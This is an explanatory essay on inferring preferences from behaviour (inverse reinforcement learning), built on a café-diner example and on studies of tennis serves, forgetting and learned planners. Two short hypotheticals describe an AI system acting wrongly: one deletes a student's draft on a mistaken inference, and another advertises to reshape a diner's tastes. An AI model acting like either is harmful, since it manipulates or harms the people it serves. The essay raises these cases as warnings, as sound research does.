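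Boredom can cause the opposite mistake. The greedy diner expects 0.4 from the fish, so she will cross the street for it as soon as boredom lowers the value of her usual lunch below 0.4. An observer who sees her do this on day forty may mistake her for a planner. A planner has no reason to wait, so only the first few lunches of a long stay are good evidence about planning.

### Free information

Telling a diner that the cook is good separates a dislike of the food from the other explanations, because once she is sure the lunch is better, neither pessimism nor greed gives her a reason to refuse it. But a strong habit might still make her refuse, and she would then seem lukewarm about the food.

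The diner also has to trust the review. Suppose the critic is right only 80% of the time. A favourable review then raises the chance she gives the cook from 1% to 4%, but on a ten-lunch stay she needs 13% before a visit is worthwhile. She refuses both on the long stay and after the review, as the lukewarm diner does, so these observations don't distinguish the two.

An observer can learn more by finding out how much a diner would pay to hear a reliable verdict before lunch. If she would otherwise stay at her usual café, the verdict is worth q(v − s) for each lunch she takes into account. The table gives the most each diner would pay, in the same units as the value of a lunch.

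| Diner | Ten lunches left | A hundred lunches left |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pessimist, q = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist, q = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Lukewarm | 0 | 0 |

The diner with a 1% hope no longer passes for greedy. She won't risk a lunch on the fish even on the long stay, but she will pay ten times as much for the verdict as she would on the short one. The greedy diner's price doesn't change. (The ordinary pessimist's price rises less because on a long stay she would try the fish anyway, so the verdict only saves her from a bad lunch.)

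### Bets and stated beliefs

A bet can measure a belief without involving the taste of fish. Suppose the observer sells a ticket that pays $10 if a panel of critics rates the cook good. The greedy diner and the lukewarm diner will each pay up to $4 for it, the pessimist up to $1, and the diner who sees only a 1% chance that the cook is good up to 10 cents. These prices identify pessimists of every degree but don't distinguish the greedy diner from the lukewarm one.

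The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have argued that bets can reveal mistakes in this way. If four in ten cooks in such towns are good and a diner with no other information pays only $1, the observer can attribute her refusal at least partly to a false belief.

The panel should announce its verdict at once. If it takes a month, a diner who considers only today will pay nothing for the ticket, and the observer will think she is certain the cook is bad. The stakes should also be small, so that a dislike of risk doesn't lower the price she will pay. Karni's objection also applies, since the price gives the right probability only if $10 is worth the same to her whether the cook is good or bad.

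Asking people what they expect is simpler than inferring it from their choices, and the economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that researchers should do so, with the answers given as probabilities. But a diner loses nothing by answering carelessly, and someone who has avoided a restaurant for years may criticise its cook to justify the habit.

### Known odds

The observer can also control what a diner believes and measure how much she values good fish. Suppose a restaurant draws its cook by lottery each morning and posts the odds on the door. On her last day in town, a diner has no later lunches to plan for, so she goes if the chance of a good cook is above s/v. The greedy diner and both pessimists switch at 60%. The lukewarm diner doesn't switch even at 100%, and someone who valued good fish at 2 would switch at 30%. The odds at which a diner switches show how much she prefers good fish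 to her usual lunch, whereas the critic's report shows only whether she prefers it.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies decisions made under uncertainty, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. If the patient is certainly having one, or certainly isn't, every sensible doctor makes the same choice, and an observer learns nothing about how the doctor weighs the two possible errors. The observer learns more from doubtful cases. A doctor who treats whenever the risk is at least 10% is acting as if missing a heart attack were nine times as bad as treating someone who isn't having one.

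The number of decisions the observer needs is provably proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the permitted error in the doctor's threshold and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many when estimating an average. If no cases fall near the threshold, watching for longer doesn't help the observer locate it more precisely.

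The observer can recover the doctor's exact trade-off even if her decisions are imperfect in some ways. For example, she may ignore one of the test results, as long as she makes the best use of the rest. Under some further conditions, the observer does not need to know what she ignores.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the observer agree about the probabilities. Suppose instead that a doctor thinks every risk is twice what it really is, and treats when she believes the risk is at least 20%. She therefore treats when the true risk is at least 10%. The observer concludes that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment, when she considers it only four times as bad.

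### Comparing short stretches of experience

A diner never chooses between outcomes directly at lunch, because she doesn't know how the fish will turn out. An observer could instead describe two short stretches of experience, or clips, and ask which she prefers. Marklund and Van Roy's method suggests a pair of such questions for the café. In their method, the person's estimate of the future cancels out when two clips end in the same place.

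In one question, she chooses between good fish and her usual for lunch, and whichever she picks, she finishes the meal knowing that the cook is good. The future is the same either way, so her answer depends only on taste. The greedy diner and the pessimist choose the fish, and the lukewarm diner chooses her usual.

In the other question, she eats her usual lunch either way and chooses whether to learn afterwards that the cook is good. With nine lunches left, the news is worth 3.6 to the pessimist and nothing to the greedy diner or the lukewarm diner. A diner who chooses both the fish and the news likes fish and plans ahead. If she still refuses to cross the street, she must expect the cook to be bad, even if the observer doesn't know what probability she has in mind.

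An observer who scores these answers by adding up only the rewards within each clip, a common method, will misread them. Since the lunches are identical, the observer would conclude that the pessimist enjoys news for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy give a similar example from chess. A player who wants only to win will prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, and an observer who ignored the rest of the game would conclude that the player enjoys capturing queens.

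Another method scores each move by how far it falls short of the best move, which works only if the person is right about what is best. Adding the person's own estimate of the future avoids both problems. It also works for people who judge a clip only by what it contains, so an observer who doesn't know whether someone looks ahead has little reason to leave the estimate out.

The proof requires that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The person must also rank clips by the futures they imagine will follow, using one consistent picture of how the world works, and believe that the end of a clip makes only a temporary difference. The café example meets the last condition because the diner leaves town after ten lunches whatever she learns. If an ending changed her life for good, the observer could mistake part of its lasting value for a reward. The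 questions are also hypothetical, and people don't always choose as they say they would.

### Other environments

Some preferences show up only when the consequences of a choice change. For example, when the diner who chooses between a salad and a burger starts waking up fresh whatever she eats, she eats fewer salads only if she was eating them to feel fresh.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when a pair of environments is enough to determine the reward. They assume softmax choice and an observer who knows how each environment works and how much the agent discounts. A false reward survives in both environments only if potential shaping can produce it in both, which means that

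Φ₁(s) − β₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − β₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)]

for every situation s and every option. The subscripts mark the two environments, and each E averages over the situations that may follow the option. If only constant Φs satisfy these equations, the observer can determine the reward up to an added constant.

In the salad example, salad and burger have the same consequences in the new environment, so the right-hand side is the same for both. The left-hand side must then be the same for both too, so Φ₁ has the same value for fresh and sluggish days. The two environments together therefore determine every reward in the problem, up to a constant.

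In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a standard calculation, which helps with larger problems that are harder to check by eye. With |S| situations, Φ has 2|S| unknown values. The observer counts the independent equations, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when there are 2|S| − 1 of them, which is 3 for the salad.

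An observer who can choose the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a method that needs a number of environments at most proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. With an error of 0.01, increasing the number of situations from ten to a thousand raises that limit by about two-thirds. An observer with a restricted choice of environments can repeatedly pick the one that rules out the most remaining rewards.

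Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the situation changes by itself, like the weather, the reward stays ambiguous no matter how many environments we observe. If the diner gets an extra reward of 1 on every sunny day, whatever she eats, this never affects her choice of lunch. The ambiguity doesn't matter for recommending restaurants, but it does for advising her on whether to move to a sunnier town.

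Rolland and colleagues warn that when an observer has to estimate how an environment works, small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the number of independent equations. Two identical environments might then seem different enough to identify the reward.

A more ordinary problem is that the diner may not realise that she now wakes up fresh after a burger. In that case, she goes on choosing burgers only as often as before, and the observer, who assumes that she knows, concludes that she likes the taste of salad.

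### Agents with different horizons

An observer can also keep the environment fixed and compare agents who discount the future at different rates. Cao and colleagues show that this too can determine the reward, if the agents share it and the observer knows each agent's discount rate.

Suppose the diner gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and a more patient friend with the same tastes gives it 90%. If they both like the taste of salad, the friend chooses the burger 62% of the time, as the diner does. If they both eat salad to feel fresh the next day, the friend values that benefit at 1.8, compared with the diner's 1, and chooses the burger 43% of the time.

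The weak point is the assumption that both have the same tastes. A friend who liked the taste of salad more, at 1.8, would also choose the burger 43% of the time. The assumption is a reasonable risk with two copies of the same program, but people who differ in patience may well differ in what they like to eat.

The observer may not know the discount factors either. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 paper by Yao and others (not the team that studied recommendations) as showing that an observer can infer both the rewards and the discount factors from the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons. This can't be true of every problem. In the salad example, the two friends might value a fresh day at 2 and give tomorrow weights of 0.5 and 0.9, or value it at 4 with weights of 0.25 and 0.45. Each friend would make the same choices either way, so an observer would need a richer problem or outside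 evidence about how patient they are.

### Tennis players and what they believe

In some settings the observer already knows the reward and can try to infer beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) do this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. They assume that a player serving a game wants only to win it, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Before each serve, the player chooses whether to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The best choice depends on how likely each serve is to land in and how likely the player is to win the point if it does. The researchers want to compare these probabilities with the player's beliefs.

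They downloaded records of 3,587 matches from 1970 to 2018, with 548,302 serve directions, and concentrated on ten pairings of six former world number ones on hard courts. They estimated the true probabilities from what happened after each serve, then calculated how often each player would win with the best choice of directions, assuming that the opponent didn't adapt. Rafael Nadal, who won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, would have won about 92%. A small improvement in points won produces a larger one in games won, since a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games.

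Anderson and colleagues fitted three models of planning to find out why such good players fell short. The server plans for the whole game in the first model, only for the current point in the second, including the second serve allowed after a miss, and only for the current serve in the third. Each model included its own estimate of the server's beliefs. Planning for the point best accounted for four pairings, planning for the serve three, and planning for the whole game one. A flexible description of the serves, with no theory of planning, did better than all three models for the other two pairings.

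The model of a server who plans the whole game could reproduce the players' serves closely, but only by giving the players overly pessimistic beliefs. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer, while the beliefs in this model implied that he would win 64%. For Andy Murray serving to Djokovic, the figures were 72% and 58%. As in the café problem, pessimism and short-sighted planning are rival explanations of the same choices, even though the reward is known here. The researchers could prefer the shorter-sighted models because they had fitted the beliefs in each model to the results of the serves as well as to the choices. Without that constraint on beliefs, the far-sighted model would have been much harder to reject.

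Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the lost games to mistaken beliefs. With accurate probabilities, Federer would win 87.0% of his service games against Djokovic by planning one point at a time and 87.7% by planning the whole game, so planning further ahead would gain him little.

The size of the mistakes is less certain. A real opponent would notice a new pattern of serves and adapt, and the researchers say only a trial on court could confirm the gains. Other evidence suggests professionals serve well. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what game theory predicts for players who can't win more often by changing the direction of their serves.

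The two studies differ partly in what they treat as the same situation. Anderson and colleagues let the chances of success depend on where the player had aimed the previous first serves. When they left out this history, they could reject the hypothesis that all serve directions were equally likely to win the point for only two of the ten pairings. So the conclusion that champions misjudge their own serves depends a good deal on how the observer describes the players' situation.

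### If the planner may be anything

Each of these tests relies on an assumption about how the agent makes decisions. A conformist who dislikes fish but eats wherever critics recommend would refuse on both short and long stays and switch when she hears that the cook is good, just as the greedy diner does. The observer could check by having the critic praise a café that she has tried and hated. Even if she refuses to go, she might still follow critics only about fish.

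Further tests can rule out some of the planners that would make the inferred preference wrong, but not all of them. A test can only reveal more of the diner's policy, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem even the whole policy is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner.

In the reversed explanation, the diner's tastes are the opposite of the greedy diner's, and she always picks the option she expects to be worse today. Good fish is worth −1 to her and her usual lunch −0.6. Before she hears that the cook is good, she expects −0.4 from the fish, so she eats her usual lunch, however long she is staying. Once she hears, she expects −1 from the fish, so she crosses the street for it. She behaves like the greedy diner in both tests in the table, and would do so in a test in any other town. Cao and colleagues can determine a reward from two environments because they have assumed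 that the agent prefers better options to worse ones.

Even two sensible planners can behave identically in every environment. Kang proves that changing moods and a liking for unpredictability lead to the same behaviour whatever the consequences of each option, so changing the consequences can't separate the two explanations. An observer would have to ask about something else, such as whether the diner would mind having her order decided by a coin weighted to match her usual habits. In the salad and burger example, the moody diner would lose about 0.66 a day because the coin's result wouldn't depend on her mood, while the diner who values being unpredictable would lose nothing.

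## Assumptions that separate the explanations, and the cost of wrong ones

An observer who can't run every test must rely on assumptions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats this as a choice about which parts of an explanation to fix in advance and which to infer. Most methods fix the beliefs and the planner and infer the reward. A researcher can instead fix the reward, for example by deciding what a medical diagnosis ought to achieve, and infer how optimistic or pessimistic each doctor seems. The paper presents the result as an "as-if" description of the doctor's behaviour and makes no claim about the doctor's actual thinking.

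If the observer fixes something at the wrong value, the error moves into whatever the observer infers.

### Correct beliefs

Under rational expectations, the observer assumes that people's beliefs match the facts. If four in ten cooks are good, the observer assumes that every diner gives the cook a 40% chance of being good, which rules out pessimism as an explanation.

The pessimist, who gives the cook only a 10% chance of being good, refuses the fish on stays of up to 13 lunches and tries it on longer ones. An observer who assumes she puts that chance at 40% can explain this only if good fish is worth between 0.664 and 0.669 to her. This estimate is precise, and observing more stays would confirm it, but it is a third too low because the real value is 1. Good fish would improve each of her lunches by 0.4, but the observer puts the improvement at 0.07 and so sees little point in finding her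 a good restaurant.

The assumption can mislead even when people's beliefs are right on average. Suppose half the diners give the cook a 10% chance, the other half give 70%, and all of them value good fish at 1. On a ten-lunch stay, only the hopeful half go. An observer who assumes everyone gives the average chance of 40% will mistake this difference in belief for a difference in taste, and conclude that half the diners value good fish at more than 0.69 and half at less.

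Assuming rational expectations is safest when people know the rules or learn the outcome of every option, including those they didn't choose. It is least safe for options they have avoided.

### A reward known in advance

Even when an observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor, potential shaping leaves one unknown number in each situation. Economists often remove this unknown by fixing the reward of one option, called the anchor, in every situation. In an example from Kang's lecture note, a bus company decides when to replace an engine, and replacement is the anchor because the observer takes the cost of a new engine as known.

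Suppose the anchor is worth 0 and the agent follows the softmax rule with α at 1. Let p₀(s) be the probability that it picks the anchor in situation s. Then

V(s) = −log p₀(s) + β E[V(s′)],

where E averages over the situations that may follow the anchor. The observer knows everything here except V, and only one set of values for V satisfies the equation in every situation. The rewards of the other options follow from those values.

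The diner eats a burger 62% of the time and a salad 38% of the time. If the observer makes salad the anchor, its reward is set to 0 whether she is fresh or sluggish. With a discount factor of 0.5, the value of either state is V = 0.97 + 0.5V, or about 1.95, and the burger's reward comes out at 0.5. This is correct, apart from a harmless constant, if she likes the taste of salad. But if she eats salad to feel fresh, its reward is 2 higher on fresh days than on sluggish ones, so it can't be 0 on both. The observer will then fail to predict that she would eat fewer salads if she woke up fresh whatever she ate.

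Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that places no restriction on the agent, which is right as far as fitting behaviour goes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the normalisation only selects one of the equivalent rewards. Behaviour in a single environment therefore can't show that the anchor is wrong. But predictions about a new environment depend on the anchor, so anyone who makes them is also making a claim about the diner.

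The same paper extends the method to observers who know the average reward across the options instead of the reward of one option. For instance, the observer might know how much the diner would enjoy her lunch, on average, if a coin toss decided between salad and burger. The extension helps only if the observer knows this average in every situation.

An anchor also can't show whether she plans ahead, so the observer still has to know the discount factor.

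### A perfect fit that predicts badly

The log-probability reward fits behaviour perfectly, but it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave when the consequences of its actions change. The reward gives the agent no reason to plan, so an observer who uses it will predict the same behaviour whatever the consequences.

Suppose the explorer has ten lunches left and follows the softmax rule with α = 10. If she ignores her future errors, she tries the fish on almost every stay. The restaurants then start choosing a cook by lottery each morning, with a 40% chance of a good one, so she learns nothing from today's lunch about tomorrow's. A first visit is now worth 0.2 less than her usual lunch, and she tries the fish 12% of the time. The observer still expects her to try it on almost every stay.

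*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives methods for estimating quantities based on either the log-probability reward or a normalised reward. An observer can therefore estimate either kind very precisely, but that precision doesn't help if the diner's real reward is a different one.

### Nearly optimal choice

Softmax choice rules out the reversed explanation, in which people pick what they like least, because it assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. It also assumes a specific form of noise. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that an assumption about noise affects the result twice, once when the researcher estimates the model and again when they use it to predict.

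Suppose a diner goes to a certain café on 10% of days. With α at 1, the softmax rule implies that she values it 2.2 less than her usual one. If the café adds a free dessert worth 1 to her, the observer expects her visits to rise to 23%. But she may go only on days when a friend is working, in which case the dessert may make no difference.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the model of noise with a limit on how much each person might be losing. Suppose a diner who gives the cook a 40% chance refuses the fish on a ten-lunch stay. If refusing costs her at most ε on average, then

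v ≤ 0.69 + ε/4.

If ε is 0.5, good fish can be worth at most about 0.82 to the diner. This limit wrongly excludes the greedy diner, who values good fish at 1 and loses 1.24 by refusing. Raising ε to 1.5 raises the limit to about 1.07, which includes her.

A different choice can raise the lower bound on v. On her last day, the diner goes to a restaurant that posts a 70% chance of a good cook. Greediness loses her no value when she has no later lunches, so the observer can set ε to 0 and conclude that v is at least 0.86. Together, the two choices put v between 0.86 and 1.07.

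Kim and colleagues prove that adding people to the data can only shrink the set of possible rewards, as long as everyone seeks the same reward. If people's behaviour varies enough in the right ways, the set can come close to the one an optimal person would reveal, even when nobody in the data is nearly optimal. They also construct cases in which methods based on softmax choice or on rankings keep a fixed error while their own method does not.

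All of this requires the stated limits to be true, and the choices can't confirm that. The method also never excludes a reward that is the same for everything, since no choice would then be a mistake. Kim and colleagues have to add rules to avoid selecting it.

### Modelling a particular weakness

An observer who suspects a specific limitation can build it into the model. Zhu, Katt and Kaski do this for forgetting in *More Than Irrational* (2026). Their simulated agent starts in a hallway, can look at an object in a room below, and earns a reward by walking to the end of the hallway that has the same object. The reward is larger the sooner it arrives. At every step, the agent may forget what it saw, with a probability that differs from agent to agent. It knows how forgetful it is and plans as well as it can.

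An agent with perfect memory looks once and walks straight to the correct end. One with a 40% chance of forgetting takes extra looks, and one with a 70% chance goes back to check. An agent that forgets at once guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the agents taking extra looks were fond of the object, and that the guesser was greedy or didn't care about the reward.

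Zhu, Katt and Kaski's program tracks many possible rates of forgetting and, for each, many versions of what the agent might currently remember. After every action, it gives more weight to the combinations that made the action likely. It recovered the true rate accurately within 100 steps. But the program was given the maze, the reward and the form that forgetting takes, so it only had to infer how forgetful the agent was and what the agent believed.

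Forgetting could also explain why a diner in the café refuses the fish. If the explorer knew that she would forget today's lunch by tomorrow, trying the fish would teach her nothing she could use, so she would refuse it, as the greedy diner does. A notebook would let her use what she learned, but it wouldn't change the greedy diner's choice.

A model that assumes the wrong human bias can be worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student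 could enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could avoid this mistake by learning how people plan instead of being told. They trained a neural network to imitate simulated agents moving around small grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version.

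Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, so the program needed assumptions. Both versions of it assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. One version also had the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, so it could learn the planner from those grids and use it to infer the rewards on the rest. The other had none of the true rewards, but started with a network trained to imitate optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

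Each method's score is the reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over all kinds of agent.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 80% |
| Planner learned from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86% |
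| Planner learned without that start | 3% |
| Exact calculation with a fixed planner | 72% |

Learning beat both fixed assumptions when all the methods used the same kind of network. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that using a network reduced accuracy by more than learning improved it, because for an optimal agent the exact calculation scored 98% and the learned planners only about 87%. This seems too pessimistic. The exact calculation did very well when its assumption was nearly right, but averaged over all the agents, it scored lower than either successful learned planner.

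The 3% score shows how much the starting point matters. Without that starting point, nothing in the program favours a planner that seeks rewards over one that avoids them.

To use this approach in the café, an observer could have the diner play a game for money, learn from it how she plans, and then interpret her lunch choices. But people may plan differently in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If she explores carefully for money but chooses lunch greedily, the observer will expect her to explore at lunch too, and will mistake her refusal to try the fish for a dislike of it.

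Jarrett and colleagues add that a neural planner is hard to interpret, so even if it succeeds, an adviser may not learn from it what is wrong. Both 2026 studies described above instead use explicit assumptions, which a reader can at least question.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Facts alone can't settle some disagreements between explanations. If the greedy diner ignores her later lunches because she plans badly, she loses 1.24 by refusing the fish, and an adviser should help her. If she cares only about today's lunch, she loses nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The observer needs a normative assumption, such as that later lunches matter as much as today's.

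The observer could ask the diner which description she accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such answers are unstable, since even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values. In a 1974 study of a gambling puzzle, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one answer. Still, asking her seems better than deciding for her, as long as the observer treats her answer as evidence that could change.

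A doubtful normative assumption can affect decisions even if the observer thinks it is probably false. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a helper that can override what a person does. Suppose the helper can advertise a chain restaurant so effectively that the diner eats there every day. If the helper leaves her alone, her ten lunches are worth 6. The helper is 95% sure that the advertising would only override her tastes, leaving her with lunches worth 5.9. It gives a 5% chance to the explanation that she would be getting exactly what she wanted, which would make the lunches worth 10. The expected value of advertising is therefore about 6.1, which is more than 6, so the helper advertises.

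It does so because it can make her want something that is easy to provide. Making the convenient explanation less likely helps only if its probability becomes small enough. A designer might do better to forbid this kind of influence outright, but would then have to say which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### A bad guess that data can't correct

In Clifton's ultimatum game, the proposer can learn from past play only the sum of the responder's dislike of unfairness and concern for reputation, and has to guess which is larger. The guess matters in a final game, where reputation no longer counts.

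The responder is certain to accept an offer just above 0.15 of the pot, which leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the proposer with about 0.95, but the responder accepts it only if the reputation explanation is right. The lower offer is better on average if the proposer is more than about 89.5% (0.85/0.95) sure of that explanation.

A proposer who is 90% sure is just above this threshold. The lower offer is worth 0.855 on average and the higher one 0.85. The proposer therefore risks almost the whole pot for an expected gain of 0.005, based on a guess that past games couldn't correct.

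Clifton says he chose this prior in order to produce a bad outcome, and a proposer who thought both explanations equally likely would make the safe offer. But opponents can also make the problem worse on purpose. A responder who cares only about his reputation has an incentive to act like someone who hates unfairness, so the proposer has reason to doubt even a long record of refusals. The café observer doesn't have this problem unless the diner knows her choices will affect the advice she gets.

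### Matching the advice to the explanation

Suppose again that four in ten cooks are good. The greedy diner, the pessimist and the lukewarm diner each have ten lunches left, and an adviser wants to help. The table gives the average effect of four kinds of help on the total value of their lunches, counting later lunches as much as today's.

| Help | Greedy | Pessimist | Lukewarm |
|---|---|---|---|
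| Persuade her to consider later lunches | +1.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her that 40% of cooks are good | 0 | +1.24 | 0 |
| Give her a reliable review of this cook | +1.60 | +1.60 | 0 |
| Take her to the fish restaurant once | +1.24 | +1.24 | −0.40 |

The greedy diner needs a reason to look ahead, the pessimist needs information, and the lukewarm diner needs neither. An adviser who mistakes greed for pessimism will quote the 40% figure to someone who already believes it. If he mistakes the lukewarm diner's dislike for greed or pessimism and takes her to the restaurant, she will enjoy her lunch less.

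The review also works for the greedy diner, as in the test with the critic. If there is no review, the adviser can explain the value of looking ahead and give the true odds. Together these help the greedy diner and the pessimist, and the lukewarm diner can ignore them. So an adviser who leaves the decision to the diner may not have to work out why she refuses.

This depends on her understanding and trusting the advice. It also isn't an option for someone who has to act on her behalf, such as the designer of a system that orders her lunch.

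### Predictions that hold under every explanation

Some questions have the same answer whichever reward is correct. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that an economist may be able to predict the effect of a change even when the data can't identify people's rewards. In an earlier version, Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi (2016) gave exact conditions for this, which they describe as easy to check. The conditions cover both how people would behave and how much better or worse off they would be. Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply their results to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' land use, and find in each case that the data determine some predictions but not others.

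The diner who chooses between salads and burgers illustrates both. Suppose a new sauce makes every burger worth 0.3 more to her. She will then choose the burger 69% of the time, whether she eats salad for its taste or to feel fresh. Suppose instead that a change raises the total reward of eating a burger, including how she feels that day, by a fifth. If she eats salad for its taste, burgers again gain 0.3 and she will still choose them 69% of the time. If she eats salad to feel fresh, the burger's reward is larger on fresh days and so rises by more. She will then choose the burger 74% of the time on fresh days and 66% on sluggish ones.

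The observer can also compare the value of a burger every day with that of a salad every day in the present environment. If each day counts half as much as the one before, the burgers are worth 1 more to her over all her future lunches under both explanations, because potential shaping adds the same amount to the value of both plans. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* estimates the values of fixed plans, among other quantities.

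The agreement disappears if the adviser wants her to be more patient. When each day counts 90% as much as the one before, burgers are worth 5 more in total than salads if she likes the taste of salad, but salads are worth 3 more if she likes feeling fresh and starts on a fresh day.

When the explanations disagree, the observer can report a range of answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest interval that contains every answer the data allow in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. Suppose the diner starts waking up fresh whatever she eats. An observer who assumes only that she doesn't dislike the taste of salad or feeling fresh can conclude that she will choose the burger between 62% and 82% of the time. A café could use that range to decide to keep burgers on the menu, but it may be too wide for deciding how many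 to order.

### Choosing without knowing the reward

An observer who has to act can choose the decision that does the least harm in the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They collect every reward that fits the evidence, find the largest loss each decision could cause under any of them, and pick the decision for which that loss is smallest.

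In one example, Alice assigns unknown values to a ball, a square and a triangle, and an observer estimates how much she prefers one route past these objects to another. The true figure is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about her tastes are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An observer who picked any compatible reward and treated it as the truth could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

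Even after being halved, the worst error is still twice the size of the quantity being estimated. The range also includes zero, so the observer can't be sure which route Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli accept that in some problems even the safest choice may be too risky, and that the observer must then gather more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

How much a cautious choice gives up depends on the problem. In the ultimatum game, the safe offer gives up at most a tenth of the pot and avoids the risk of losing 0.85 of it. A proposer who is rightly 90% sure that the responder would accept the lower offer gives up only 0.005 of the pot on average by playing safe.

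Caution does more harm in the café. Suppose the observer knows that the cook is good and has to order a diner's next ten lunches. She has refused the fish so far, and the observer thinks that she is greedy and gave the cook a 40% chance of being good. Good fish could then be worth anything from 0 to 1.5 to her, compared with 0.6 for her usual lunch. The safest plan is fish on six days and her usual lunch on four, which leaves her at most 3.6 worse off than having the better meal every day. But it is never the best plan, because she should have whichever meal is worth more to her on all ten days.

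The answer also depends heavily on the most extreme reward the observer allows. If she might have given the cook only a 20% chance, good fish could be worth as much as 3 to her, and the safest plan becomes fish on eight days out of ten. The observer may think this very unlikely, but the method doesn't weight rewards by how likely they are. Leaving out the extreme case would bring back the kind of assumption the observer was trying to avoid.

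If the observer can change the order after the first day, a better plan is for the diner to eat the fish once and say whether she wants it again. At worst, she loses one lunch worth 0.6.
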